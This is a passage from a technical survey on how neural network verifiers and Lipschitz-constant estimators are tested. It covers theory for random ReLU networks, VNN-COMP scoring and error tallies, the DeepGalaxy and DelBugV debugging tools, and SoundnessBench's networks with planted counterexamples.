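For random networks, unlike trained ones, mathematicians can prove what the Lipschitz constant should roughly be, and the proofs apply to networks far larger than exact methods can handle. The most precise result for ReLU networks is the theorem of Dirksen and colleagues that helped explain why the product of norms gets looser with depth. Its full statement covers networks with d inputs, L hidden layers of N units each, one output and no biases. The weights are independent normal numbers with variance 2/N, except in the last layer, where the variance is 1. If d is at least 3, d·ln(eL) is at least C, and N is at least C·dL⁶·ln(eL), then with probability at least 1 − exp(−c·d·ln(eL))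 the constant for every p-norm lies between c and C times

√d · √ln(eL) for p ≤ 2, and d^(1−1/p) · √ln(eL) for p ≥ 2.

C and c are fixed positive numbers whose values the theorem doesn't give.

Earlier results were much less precise. *Upper and lower bounds for the Lipschitz constant of random neural networks* (2023) gives bounds for the Euclidean constant that match for networks with one hidden layer, but for deeper networks the gap between them grows exponentially with depth. Dirksen and colleagues disclose that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra drafted the proof of the new lower bound for deep networks, and that they then checked and rewrote it.

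The lower bound also holds for networks with biases. Far from the origin, the biases hardly matter and the network behaves like the same network without them, so its Lipschitz constant is at least as large as that of the network without biases, whatever the biases are. The upper bound needs more assumptions. If the biases are drawn from a fixed symmetric distribution with a bounded density and thin tails, and the layers are wide enough, the upper bound holds with √L + √ln N in place of √ln(eL). With one hidden layer, the upper and lower bounds match for arbitrary biases as long as N is at least C·d.

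Evangelidis and Krahmer (2026), in *Width Independent Bounds for the Local Lipschitz Constant of Deep Neural Networks*, prove an upper bound that doesn't grow with width, both at random initialization and throughout lazy training, a regime in which the weights stay close to their starting values. Their theorem requires smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU. According to Dirksen and colleagues, it concerns the Euclidean constant, and the bound grows exponentially with depth. Guarantees for random networks rarely extend to trained networks as this one does, but the weights of many networks move further from their starting values than lazy training allows.

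The theorem for ReLU networks cannot replace an exact solver such as LipMIP, because its constants are unknown and it requires very wide networks. For a network with three hidden layers that takes 784-pixel images, it requires at least 1.2 million units per layer, even if the constant C is only 1. Chen and colleagues' networks, with 80 inputs and 80 ReLUs, would meet the width condition for one hidden layer only if C were exactly 1. Even then, the theorem would not apply, because their weight matrices are banded.

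We can use the theory to check how a tool's results grow with the number of inputs, d. If we double d and keep the layers wide enough, the ℓ∞ constant of such a network should roughly double. If a tool's claimed upper bounds grew only like √d, they would have to be wrong from some size on. We would know this without computing any exact constants, but we wouldn't know at which size the error starts.

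### When sampling is a good reference

Dirksen and colleagues also show, in a result directly relevant to the sampled lower bound, that the gradient of a wide random network with symmetric biases behaves much like a list of d independent normal numbers at any fixed nonzero input. With 784 inputs and the weights above, each entry has variance about 1. The gradient's Euclidean length is then about 28, the sum of its absolute entries about 626, and its largest absolute entry about 3.4.

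Without biases, the Euclidean and ℓ∞ constants exceed the values at a single point by at most a fixed factor times √ln(eL), so one backpropagation pass comes within that factor of the maximum over all inputs. But the ℓ1 constant, which is the largest gradient entry over all inputs, is of order √784 = 28, while a typical point gives 3.4. Even the largest value from 50,000 sampled points would be less than 6 if the entries were exactly normal.

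Chen and colleagues worked with the ℓ∞ constant, so sampling should be a reasonable reference for random networks similar to theirs. The same sampler would be a poor reference for the ℓ1 constant of large random networks, so a false upper bound would be more likely to pass. Good sampling results on random networks also don't carry over to networks with rare steep regions like Goodfellow's ramps, because random weights of this kind produce roughly the same slope at most inputs.

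### How trained networks differ

In a random network with symmetric biases, each ReLU is on with probability one half at any fixed nonzero input, independently of the others, if we ignore the tiny chance that a whole layer is off. So a test on random networks runs the code for both states about equally often. Few units change state between two nearby inputs. Without biases, the probability that a first-layer unit changes state between two inputs is the angle between them divided by 180°, or about 6% for inputs 10° apart.

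Training removes this symmetry and can leave units that are on or off for practically all of the data. Such units are easy for a verifier because it doesn't have to consider both states.

Random networks also have little robustness to verify. Dirksen and colleagues cite several proofs that most inputs to a random network have an adversarial example nearby. In a rough calculation for a network with no biases and 784 inputs of typical size 0.5, the output is typically around 9 and the absolute gradient entries sum to about 626. Changing each input by about 0.015 in the right direction would therefore bring the output to zero, if the slope stays about the same along the way. At a radius of 0.1 per pixel, most claims that a random network's answer doesn't change are false. Random networks are thus suitable for catching false proofs at that radius, but they offer few true properties for testing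 whether a verifier can find a proof.

By contrast, Chen and colleagues certified 67.6% of the test images at a radius of 0.1 for a trained MNIST network with 500 ReLUs. They also compared the global bounds for this network with the sampled slope, which shows roughly how loose the bounds are relative to each other.

| Network | HR-2 divided by steepest sample | Shor's relaxation divided by HR-2 |
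|---|---|---|
| Random, 80 inputs, 80 ReLUs | 1.31 to 1.46 | nearly 1 |
| Trained, 784 inputs, 500 ReLUs | 1.50 | 1.23 |

HR-2's bound was about as tight on the trained network as on the random ones. Shor's relaxation nearly tied with HR-2 on the random networks, but its global bound was 23% higher than HR-2's on the trained network. Chen and colleagues attribute the near tie to the random networks' small size. Their lack of training may also have contributed, but the experiment can't separate the effects of size and training because the trained network is also much larger. The trained network comes from a paper on certified defences, so such bounds may be unusually tight on it.

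In another experiment, they kept the size fixed and trained a network with 80 inputs and 80 ReLUs to tell points near a sphere of radius 1 from points near a sphere of radius 2. They tried to certify a million random points with bounds from HR-2 and LipOpt-3. At a radius of 0.01, HR-2 certified 87.5% of the points and LipOpt-3 certified 69.0%. At 0.05, the figures were 37.2% and 0%. HR-2 had also given tighter bounds than LipOpt-3 on dense random networks of this size, so the ranking was the same after training, at least on this one network.

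Trends in random networks are less likely to hold for trained ones. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) compares networks with 64 units per layer before and after training on MNIST1D, a small data set modelled on MNIST. After training, the upper and lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant both rose with each layer beyond the second, roughly following a power law. At initialization, the lower bounds showed no such rise with depth or width. This agrees with the theory, in which the constant of a random network grows by a factor of only about 1.24 between two and five hidden layers. There was only one trained network for each of five depths, so the exact form of the trend is uncertain, but anyone who had studied only the random networks would have predicted the wrong trend for the trained ones. Jordan and Dimakis likewise found that the exact constant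 of a small network rose during training.

### Arguing from small networks to large ones

Researchers often extend the evidence by checking a method exactly on small networks and by weaker means on large ones. Weng, Zhang and colleagues did this for Fast-Lin and Fast-Lip, which they proposed in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018). Fast-Lin encloses each ReLU between straight lines and computes a radius within which the network's answer can't change. Fast-Lip, called FastLip in Jordan and Dimakis's comparison, computes such a radius from a bound on the local Lipschitz constant. On small MNIST networks, the team used Reluplex to find the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example. Reluplex could not finish on large networks, so there they used attacks, which give only an upper limit on that distance.

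Let r be the certified radius, t the true distance and a the size of the attack's perturbation, so that r ≤ t ≤ a if the method is sound. On a small network we know t, and the ratio t/r measures how loose the certificate is. On a large network we know only a/r, which is the product of a/t and t/r. If a/r is 10, the certificate may be ten times too small, or it may be exact and the attack's perturbation ten times larger than necessary. To tell these cases apart, we would have to assume that t/r stays about the same as networks grow.

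In Jordan and Dimakis's comparison on small networks, FastLip's error was about six times as large on the synthetic networks as on the MNIST ones, so there is no single error figure to apply to large networks.

As with any proven bound, soundness carries over to other networks more easily than tightness does, but some errors may appear only in larger networks, for example when rounding errors accumulate over many layers. An attack would reveal such an error only if it succeeded with a perturbation smaller than the certified radius.

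Newer estimators have the same limits on larger networks. *ECLipsE* (2024) uses a matrix decomposition to speed up estimation for deep networks, and reports much faster runs with estimates comparable to those of the best existing methods. This is good evidence about speed and relative tightness, but if the existing methods return three times the true constant on those networks, a comparable estimate is also about three times the true constant.

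Its successor *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* uses a reference value that can be computed for networks of any size. In a region where no ReLU switches, the gradient at any point gives the exact local constant. The paper reports that the method's upper bounds approach this value, computed by automatic differentiation, as the region shrinks. This check works on both trained and random networks, and it would catch a missing factor or a wrongly ordered matrix product. It doesn't test how well the method handles ReLUs that may switch, because a small enough region has none.

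## Comparing tools with one another when the right answer is unknown

When a network is too large for an exact method and nobody built it to have a known answer, developers usually check a verifier by running other verifiers on the same instance. If one reports a proof and another reports a counterexample, at least one is wrong. The largest comparison of this kind is the annual competition VNN-COMP. In 2026 it covered 13 tools and 3,618 instances on 553 networks, the largest of which was an image classifier with 138 million parameters.

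### How VNN-COMP judges an answer

Under the rules in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the organisers run every tool on rented cloud machines with a time limit for each instance. A correct proof or counterexample scores 10 points, an incorrect answer loses 150, and a timeout, a crash or "unknown" scores 0. The organisers add up each tool's points on each benchmark, a set of related instances, and rescale the totals so that the best tool gets 100. Negative totals count as zero.

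The true answer is generally unknown, so the rules require any tool that claims a violation to submit a counterexample. The organisers then run the network on that input with a reference program. If the input is in the allowed region and the output violates the property, the claim is correct, and every tool that reported a proof for that instance has made an error. If the counterexample is missing or fails the check, the claim of a violation counts as an error. If no tool submits a valid counterexample, every claimed proof counts as correct. In 2026, a counterexample that passed only within a small numerical tolerance earned points but did not count against tools that had reported a proof.

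The organisers cannot check a proof by running the network, so a false one loses points only if another participant finds a counterexample. The penalty is 15 times the reward, so claiming a proof raises a tool's expected score whenever the chance of being refuted is below 1 in 16. A false proof therefore carries little risk of a penalty on instances whose counterexamples are very hard to find.

The two latest editions of VNN-COMP used the burden-of-proof rule, not the majority voting that Troxell and colleagues describe. The 2026 report and its predecessor, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), state the rule in almost identical words, and neither mentions a vote. Under this rule, one valid counterexample overrules any number of claimed proofs. If there is no valid counterexample, a single claimed proof overrules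 any number of claimed violations. Troxell and colleagues may have had an earlier edition in mind.

### Proofs that nobody could refute

The 2023 edition shows how a faulty proof can go undetected. One of its benchmarks consisted of vision transformers, image classifiers built from the kind of layers used in language models. No participant found a counterexample on any instance, and Marabou reported that it had verified all of them. Zhou and colleagues recount that this result later turned out to be unsound because of a problem in how Marabou used an external solver. Comparing the tools could not have revealed the problem, because there were no counterexamples to contradict Marabou's claimed proofs, and a verifier that runs out of time doesn't contradict them either. The properties may all be true, although Marabou had not proven them.

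SobolBox, which entered the competition in 2025 and 2026, reports "proven" without attempting a proof. It evaluates the network at evenly spread points, searches nearby for the most extreme outputs, and reports "proven" if none of the outputs it finds violates the property. Its developer calls these results "high-confidence but unsound", but the competition credits them unless someone refutes them. In 2025, when the organisers checked counterexamples without any tolerance, SobolBox got credit for 1,122 proofs, compared with 1,074 for PyRAT, a verifier that computes guaranteed bounds.

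In 2026 SobolBox earned points for one of these unsupported answers on an instance that the leading verifiers could not settle. The cGAN benchmark has 21 instances, all about networks that generate images. The two highest-ranked tools, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, each proved 8 properties and found 12 counterexamples. SobolBox got credit for 9 proofs, so at least one of its claimed proofs was for a property that α,β-CROWN could not prove and no tool could refute. SobolBox also made two errors on this benchmark, which brought its total below zero.

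### Incorrect results in 2025 and 2026

The next table gives the number of incorrect results in the regular track, which contains the benchmarks that at least half of the participants voted for. A dash means the tool did not take part.

| Tool | 2025, no tolerance | 2025, tolerance of 10⁻⁶ | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | – | – | 955 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
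| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | – | – | 14 |
| ACT | – | – | 10 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Some counterexamples violated the property on one computer but not on another, so Kaulen and colleagues published two sets of results, one of which used a tolerance to accept borderline counterexamples. The tolerance raised the total number of errors from 62 to 495. Each tool lost exactly as many credited proofs as it gained errors, so all 433 new errors were claimed proofs that now counted as wrong because of a borderline counterexample.

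In 2026, errors by tools other than Agate were concentrated on a few benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Instances | Errors by Agate | Errors by other tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP (sentence classification) | 1,080 | 661 | NeuralSAT 86, nnenum 54 |
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 186 | 46 | ACT 3, nnenum 1 |
| Dist Shift (detecting unusual inputs) | 72 | 8 | ACT 7 |
| cGAN (image generation) | 21 | 18 | SobolBox 2 |
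| MalBeWare (malware classification) | 150 | 6 | nnenum 2 |
| Cersyve (safety of controllers) | 12 | 6 | nnenum 1 |

NeuralSAT's other eight errors, and all those of SuperSimple, CORA and α,β-CROWN, were on other benchmarks.

Ladner and colleagues include an explanation only for Agate. Its developer reports that a last-minute bug in the code that prepares counterexamples made them invalid, which contributed to the poor result. The error counts mostly fit this explanation. On safeNLP, 662 instances have a counterexample, and Agate made 661 errors. But Agate also made one error on a benchmark of networks used in computer systems, where α,β-CROWN proved all 194 properties. On a power grid benchmark, α,β-CROWN proved 62 of 69 properties, so at most 7 can be false, but Agate made 15 errors. Unless some of those proofs are wrong, Agate also reported violations that don't exist, so it probably had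 a second fault.

The same kind of arithmetic helps identify ACT's errors. On Dist Shift, 64 properties hold and 8 are false. ACT got credit for all 64 proofs and one counterexample, so its seven errors were on the other seven false properties. For each, it either claimed a proof or submitted a counterexample that failed the check. On ACAS Xu, in at least two of its three errors, ACT claimed a violation where other tools had proven the property. The competition's count therefore combines false proofs, which could lead someone to trust an unsafe network, with invalid counterexamples, which anyone can detect by running the network.

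NeuralSAT's increase from 5 errors to 94 is harder to explain, because both reports list the same version of the program. If that is accurate, the difference must come from the instances or the checking. In 2026 the organisers began to require that a counterexample lie exactly inside the allowed region, so one that rounding had pushed slightly outside would now fail. This may account for many of the 86 errors on safeNLP, but the report doesn't give a cause. Because of these errors, NeuralSAT scored zero on safeNLP even though it answered 89.2% of the instances correctly. If it had returned "unknown" on those 86 instances, it would have finished third overall instead of fourth, about one point ahead of PyRAT.

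Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code, came second overall and had no incorrect results. No other participant refuted any of the 1,947 proofs it received credit for in the regular track, which is the most the competition's rules can establish about any tool's proofs.

The organisers do have some instances with known answers. The SAT ReLU benchmark translates 100 random logical formulas into networks with one hidden layer, using components like those in the proof that verification is NP-hard. Half of the formulas are satisfiable. The designer knows which ones, so a false proof would be detectable even if no participant found a counterexample. Vibecheck and NeuralSAT answered all 100 correctly in 2026. However, in both reports, using known answers as ground truth is only an idea to explore in future.

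### Agreement between related tools

If two tools disagree, at least one is wrong, but two that agree can both be wrong. Their agreement is stronger evidence if they fail independently. Suppose each of three verifiers has a 1% chance of reporting a false proof on some instance. All three will do so once in a million times if their failures are independent, but once in a hundred if the failures come from code they share.

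Many of the competing tools share code, developers or an external solver. SuperSimple computes its bounds with auto_LiRPA, the library at the core of α,β-CROWN, so a bug there could lead both to the same false proof. Zhou and colleagues have found a bug that two verifiers shared. The team behind NNV also wrote n2v, a new version of the same tool in another programming language. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Vibecheck can all call the commercial solver Gurobi.

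Separately written programs can share a mistake in the underlying mathematics. If two teams had independently implemented LipSDP-Network, their programs would have produced the same false bounds.

### Generating disagreements with DeepGalaxy

Competitions compare tools on a fixed set of instances, whereas Xie and Zhang (2022), in *DeepGalaxy*, automatically generated new instances to look for disagreements between tools, a method called differential testing. They started from one MNIST network with three hidden layers of 50 neurons and one property, that the label stays the same within a distance of 0.1 of a given image.

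In each round, DeepGalaxy picks an instance from its pool and changes either the network or the property. It has five ways to change the network:

- add random noise to the weights;
- shuffle the weights that lead into one neuron;
- set the weights that lead out of a neuron to zero;
- flip the sign of a neuron's input;
- swap two neurons in the same layer.

DeepGalaxy changes a property by adding to, subtracting from, removing or swapping its constants, for example by increasing the distance from 0.1 to 0.15. It then runs all the verifiers on the new instance. If one of them crashes or gives a different answer from the others, DeepGalaxy reports a possible bug. Otherwise it adds the instance to the pool, where later rounds can change it further.

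Xie and Zhang tested three verifiers and found two bugs in Marabou, two in ERAN and one in Neurify. A round of testing took 39.6 seconds on average. ERAN's developers confirmed both of its bugs and fixed one, while the other three remained unconfirmed. The paper doesn't describe the bugs individually, so it is unclear how many were wrong answers and how many were crashes.

DeepGalaxy uses a form of majority voting, attributing a bug to the verifier whose answer differs from the rest. If two of the three verifiers made the same mistake, it would attribute the bug to the correct one. A counterexample would show which answer is right, and Xie and Zhang inspected the reported bugs by hand, but the algorithm itself only compares answers. It also has to treat "unknown" carefully, because ERAN's analysis is incomplete and may correctly return "unknown" where Marabou returns a proof.

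The noise added to the weights has a standard deviation of 0.5, which is large for a network with 784 inputs and would probably overwhelm the trained weights. Many of the modified networks may therefore behave like random networks, which have few true robustness properties to prove at a distance of 0.1.

Some changes to the property could be used to test a single verifier. If a label stays the same within a distance of 0.15, it also stays the same within 0.1. A verifier that proves the property at 0.15 but reports a counterexample at 0.1 has therefore given at least one wrong answer. DeepGalaxy generates such pairs of instances but compares only the answers of different verifiers.

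### Shrinking a failing instance with DelBugV

A disagreement on a network with thousands of neurons is difficult to debug. *DelBugV* (Elsaleh and Katz, 2023) automatically makes the network smaller while ensuring that the verifier still fails on it. The user supplies the instance, the faulty verifier and a second verifier, called the oracle, that gave the right answer.

Elsaleh and Katz decide which verifier is faulty by running the network on the reported counterexample. If the counterexample is valid, the verifier that claimed a proof is wrong, and if it is invalid, the verifier that reported it is wrong. DelBugV then tries one simplification after another. It keeps a simplification if the faulty verifier returns an invalid counterexample or if the two verifiers still give opposite answers. If either verifier times out or crashes, DelBugV undoes the change and moves on. When the original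 fault is an invalid counterexample, DelBugV can work without the other verifier.

The simplifications are designed to preserve the network's output at the counterexample. The first replaces a whole layer of ReLUs with a linear map. ReLUs that are on at the counterexample become the identity, and those off become zero. The layer then merges with the next one. The second does the same for convolutional layers. The third merges two neurons in the same layer.

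The paper's example network has one input, two hidden layers of three ReLUs each, and one output. The instance asks whether any x between 5 and 10 gives an output y between 5 and 10. The answer is yes, because x = 5 gives y = 5. At this input, the second hidden layer receives 4, 2 and −2, so its first two ReLUs are on. Fixing them on and the third off turns the last two layers into one linear formula,

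y = 6 + 0.2r₁ + 0.75r₂ − 0.5r₃,

where r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the outputs of the first hidden layer. There only the third ReLU is on, with r₃ = 7 − x. Fixing that layer too leaves

y = 0.5x + 2.5.

This formula gives the same output as the original network at x = 5, but not at other inputs. At x = 10, for example, the original gives 6 and the formula gives 7.5. If a verifier still reports that no such x exists, the formula makes the error easy to see.

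Elsaleh and Katz used DelBugV to shrink the networks behind 13 disagreements from the 2021 competition, which involved Marabou, NNV, nnenum and NeuralVerification.jl. Eleven of the disagreements were on ACAS Xu networks with 310 neurons, which DelBugV reduced to between 6 and 13 neurons. It reduced the other two networks from 1,306 neurons to 11 and from 9,326 to 12. The average reduction was 96.8%, and replacing ReLUs with linear maps accounted for about two thirds of it.

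The counts after reduction seem to treat the whole input layer as a single neuron. The network with 1,306 neurons classifies MNIST images, so it has 784 inputs, and none of the simplifications removes inputs. If each input were counted both before and after reduction, deleting all the hidden neurons would reduce the total by 39%. The reduced network is still far easier to debug, because the difficulty of an instance comes from its hidden neurons.

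In six of the 13 cases, the verifiers still disagreed when no hidden layer was left and the function was purely linear. Such a fault is unlikely to come from how a verifier handles ReLUs or splits regions. It is more likely to be in the code that reads the network and the property, or that writes out the counterexample.

After a simplification step, the faulty verifier might be right and the oracle wrong. DelBugV would accept that step because the answers still differ. Elsaleh and Katz consider this unlikely because each change is small, and suggest using several oracles that must agree. Rerunning the reported counterexample after every step would also detect the switch, because one of two opposite answers always comes with a counterexample. The faulty verifier might also start to fail for a different reason, and the small network would then trigger a real bug but not the original one.

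### Testing the bounds inside a verifier

A verifier's final answer can be right even if a calculation behind it is wrong, so it also helps to check the intermediate steps. Many verifiers compute lower and upper bounds for every neuron over the whole input region. ACT tests its bounds by running the network on sampled inputs and checking that each neuron's value stays within its bounds. A value outside them proves that the bounds are wrong. The test needs no second verifier, and it can point to the layer where the error first appears.

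In the small network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), with x between −1 and 2, the second ReLU receives values between −2 and 1. If a bug reversed the sign of the bias, the program would compute bounds of 0 and 3, and two thirds of random inputs would expose the error by producing values below 0. If the upper bound were 0.99 instead of 1, only inputs above 1.99 would expose the error, but a thousand random inputs would still include at least one of these about 96% of the time.

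Checking bounds on random inputs becomes much less effective as the number of inputs grows, as does CLEVER's sampling. Suppose a neuron adds up ten inputs, each between 0 and 1, and a bug gives an upper bound of 8.5 instead of 10. A random input exceeds 8.5 only about 16 times in a million, so 10,000 samples would miss the error 85% of the time. Setting all ten inputs to 1 would reveal it. Corners of the region, or inputs found by an attack, are therefore better tests than random points. Loose bounds also make errors harder to find, because a miscalculated bound may still lie well outside the range of the neuron's values.

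ACT's ten incorrect results in 2026 show that this check doesn't catch every kind of error. If some of them were invalid counterexamples, the check could not have caught those, because a program can compute correct bounds and still write out the wrong input.

### How benchmarks change the ranking

Comparisons can also show which verifier is best, though this depends on the instances. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, compared eight complete verifiers on 79 image classifiers used in earlier papers, 41 trained on MNIST and 38 on CIFAR-10. He tested 100 images per network, with a one-hour limit per instance. He used the tools' default settings, as an ordinary user would, whereas developers in VNN-COMP can tune their tools to the benchmarks. The table gives the number of instances solved, out of 2,500 per data set, for ReLU networks without pooling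 layers and a perturbation of 0.012 per pixel.

| Verifier | Hardware | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriNet | CPU | 1,799 | 841 |
| nnenum | CPU | 1,754 | 76 |
| Marabou | CPU | 1,001 | 400 |
| Neurify | CPU | 871 | 915 |
| BaBSB | CPU | 358 | 307 |
| α,β-CROWN | GPU | 2,247 | 1,828 |
| MN-BaB | GPU | 2,103 | 1,639 |
| BaDNB | GPU | 1,188 | 2,332 |

The best verifier on MNIST was not the best on CIFAR-10, either among the CPU-based tools or among the GPU-based ones. Of the CPU-based tools, nnenum was a close second on MNIST but last on CIFAR-10. BaDNB was last of the GPU-based tools on MNIST but first on CIFAR-10.

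The MNIST ranking mainly reflects how good the tools are at proving properties, and the CIFAR-10 ranking how good they are at finding counterexamples. Of the instances that at least one CPU-based verifier solved, König recorded 91% as proven on MNIST and 97% as violated on CIFAR-10. The split is approximate, because he recorded an answer as a proof when a verifier did not return a counterexample. Compatibility also affects the results. Neurify failed on many MNIST networks because it doesn't accept images stored in a three-dimensional format, and many CIFAR-10 instances produced errors related to the structure of the network.

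The size of the perturbation also changes the ranking. König repeated the experiment with nine perturbation sizes between 0.004 and 0.04. On MNIST, Marabou was well behind most other CPU-based tools at small perturbations but matched or outperformed them at large ones.

To measure what each tool adds, König also counted the instances that only that tool could solve. α,β-CROWN solved the most MNIST instances of the three GPU-based tools, but it was never the only one of the three to solve an instance. Across all nine perturbation sizes, Marabou solved 784 MNIST instances that no other CPU-based tool could, the highest such count among the CPU-based tools.

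This measure gives a verifier the most credit for the answers that other tools confirm least. König counted every definite answer as solved because the true answers were unknown. No other CPU-based verifier had an answer that could contradict any of Marabou's 784, so any false proof among them would have made Marabou look more useful.

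## Networks with planted counterexamples: SoundnessBench

Benchmark designers often remove the instances where one participant's counterexample could expose another's false proof. Kaulen and colleagues describe a set of vision transformers whose designers attacked every instance and dropped those where the attack succeeded. The same team kept some instances with counterexamples in a set of convolutional image classifiers to expose unsound verifiers. But many verifiers first run their own attack and, if it succeeds, report the counterexample without running the code that produces proofs.

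SoundnessBench, which Zhou and colleagues released in 2024 and revised in December 2025, consists of networks with counterexamples that attacks fail to find. Its designers choose each counterexample first, then train the network to give a wrong answer there and correct answers in the rest of the region. Any claimed proof that the network is correct throughout the region is therefore false.

### A wrong answer near one corner

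For each network, Zhou and colleagues draw 20 input points with coordinates between −1 and 1, and give each point a random label, 0 or 1. The region around each point contains all inputs within ε of it in every coordinate, where ε is 0.2 or 0.5. They redraw the points until no two regions overlap.

Ten of the regions each have a planted counterexample. It differs from the central point by between 0.98ε and ε in every coordinate, with a random sign for each, so it lies close to a corner of the region. A region with 10 inputs has 1,024 corners, and one with 25 inputs has about 34 million. The other ten, the regular instances, have no planted point and are included so that a developer can't assume that every proof is wrong.

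Training minimizes the sum of two losses. Write c for a planted counterexample, y for the correct label, y′ for the wrong one, and f_y(c) for the network's score for label y at c. The first loss is the average over the ten planted points of

max(0, f_y(c) − f_y′(c) + λ), with λ = 0.01.

This loss falls to zero once the wrong label leads by 0.01, so a larger lead doesn't reduce it further. The usual classification loss, cross-entropy, would keep falling as the lead grew, and Zhou and colleagues found that a large lead makes the counterexample easier for attacks to find. The paper prints the score for y at the central point instead of at c, which looks like a misprint because the label the network predicts at c depends on both scores at c.

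The second loss covers all 20 regions and pushes the other way. In every epoch, meaning every pass through the data, an attack searches each region for a point where the network does badly. The attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts at a random point, repeatedly steps in the direction that makes the error worse, and moves back inside whenever it leaves the region. Let W be the set of perturbations that the attack has found for the region around x₀ in the last 300 epochs. The loss for this region is

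(1/|W|) · Σ CE(f(x₀ + δ), y), summed over all δ in W,

where CE is the cross-entropy, which is small when the network strongly favours the correct label. Ordinary adversarial training uses only the newest perturbation. Here that fails, because correcting the network at a new point often breaks it at an older one while the planted counterexamples pull in the opposite direction. The window forces the network to stay right at up to 300 points per region at once.

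Zhou and colleagues tested the window and the margin loss in four settings, with five random seeds each. No counterexamples stayed hidden with a window of 1 or 10 epochs. On average, 3.6 to 8.0 out of ten stayed hidden with a window of 100 epochs, and 5.8 to 10 with a window of 300. Without the margin loss, the average was at most 1.2.

After 5,000 epochs of training, SoundnessBench tested the finished networks with much stronger attacks. It ran PGD with 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each, compared with up to 150 starts of 150 steps during training. It also ran AutoAttack, which combines several attack methods. All 260 planted points fooled their networks as intended, but the attacks found counterexamples for 54 instances, which were removed. The remaining 206 are the part of the benchmark with known answers.

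The surviving counterexamples are hard to find because the patches of wrong answers around them are tiny. On a network with average pooling and ε = 0.5, moving each coordinate of the planted point by about 0.00026 was enough, on average, to restore the correct label. On a vision transformer, the distance was 0.00073. If the patch on the first network were a cube reaching 0.00026 in each direction, it would fill about 10⁻⁸² of the volume of a region with 25 inputs. These patches resemble the narrow ramps that Goodfellow built by hand against CLEVER, except that training produces them.

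### Twenty-six networks

The benchmark has 26 networks with nine architectures. Four of the architectures are convolutional with ReLUs, and one of these includes average pooling. Two are fully connected with ReLUs, two are convolutional with tanh or sigmoid activations, and the last is a small vision transformer. The fully connected networks take 10 numbers as input. The others take images of 5 by 5 pixels with one or three colour channels, which makes 25 or 75 numbers.

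These inputs are far smaller than a photograph, but the largest fully connected networks have about 4,100 hidden units, far more than exact Lipschitz computation can handle.

The attacks missed at least seven out of ten planted counterexamples on 22 of the 26 networks. They missed only one on the two average-pooling networks with ε = 0.2 combined, and only one on one of the sigmoid networks.

### False proofs in three verifiers

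Zhou and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT in two modes each, one that splits the problem by activation state and one that splits the input region. They also ran PyRAT and the 2023 and 2024 competition versions of Marabou. Each run had a time limit of 100 seconds. The table gives the number of false proofs on the average-pooling networks with hidden counterexamples, and on the other networks where a verifier made a false claim.

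| Network | ε | Inputs | Hidden counterexamples | α,β-CROWN, activations | α,β-CROWN, inputs | NeuralSAT, activations | NeuralSAT, inputs | Marabou 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pooling | 0.2 | 75 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average pooling | 0.5 | 25 | 9 | 9 | 6 | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| Average pooling | 0.5 | 75 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tanh | 0.2 | 75 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
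| Vision transformer | 0.2 | 25 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Vision transformer | 0.2 | 75 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

PyRAT and Marabou 2024 made no false claims. Neither did any verifier on the 16 ReLU networks without pooling, which have 137 hidden counterexamples.

The false proofs by α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from the same bug in auto_LiRPA, the library both use to compute bounds. The bug affected average pooling, in which a layer slides a window across its input and outputs the average of the numbers at each position. auto_LiRPA computed bounds as if the stride, the distance the window moves each time, always equalled the window's width. When the two differed, the library returned wrong bounds without warning.

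Four numbers are enough to see how such a mistake can lead to a false proof. Let a, b, c and d lie between −1 and 1, and suppose a network averages neighbouring pairs with stride 1 and adds up the results. The sum is

(a + b)/2 + (b + c)/2 + (c + d)/2 = a/2 + b + c + d/2,

which can be as large as 3. A program that expects stride 2 would leave out the middle pair and compute a maximum of 2. It would then "prove" that the sum always stays below 2.5. This is a simplified picture and not the library's actual code, but any input that feeds into two windows invites the same kind of error.

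On the second network in the table, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both falsely proved all nine instances when they split by activations, so a comparison between the two would have shown agreement. Zhou and colleagues passed their test cases to the developers of auto_LiRPA, who fixed the bug, and both verifiers now use the corrected version. Reruns of α,β-CROWN with five random seeds reproduced the false proofs. The paper's appendix attributes them to a network that has no hidden counterexamples according to the main results, so the network label is probably wrong.

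Nobody has found the cause of Marabou's errors, but its developers suspect the way it works with the quadratic-programming part of Gurobi. As in the 2023 competition, Marabou 2023 claimed a proof for every regular instance on the vision transformers, so its answers there hardly depended on whether a counterexample existed. The 2024 version no longer accepts vision transformers. It made no false claims on the tanh networks, but it didn't prove any of the regular instances there either, so these results don't show whether the fault is gone.

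### Fuzzing and the size of a network

Zhou and colleagues justify the small scale by comparing their benchmark to fuzzing, which tests software by feeding it artificial inputs meant to make it fail. These inputs don't have to resemble anything a user would enter. The researchers add that many verifiers time out on large networks or reject them, and neither outcome exposes a bug.

The pooling error fits this argument because it needs only a layer with overlapping windows. Earlier evidence fits too, since a counterexample with two neurons refuted LipSDP-Network, and Elsaleh and Katz shrank failing instances to versions with about a dozen neurons that still failed. An error in the rule for one type of layer should appear in any network with that layer, small or large.

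For such errors, a layer's settings matter more than its size. If the designers had chosen pooling windows that don't overlap, auto_LiRPA's assumption would have held and the benchmark would have missed the bug, however large the networks were. The listed architectures include no max pooling, so the results don't cover that layer.

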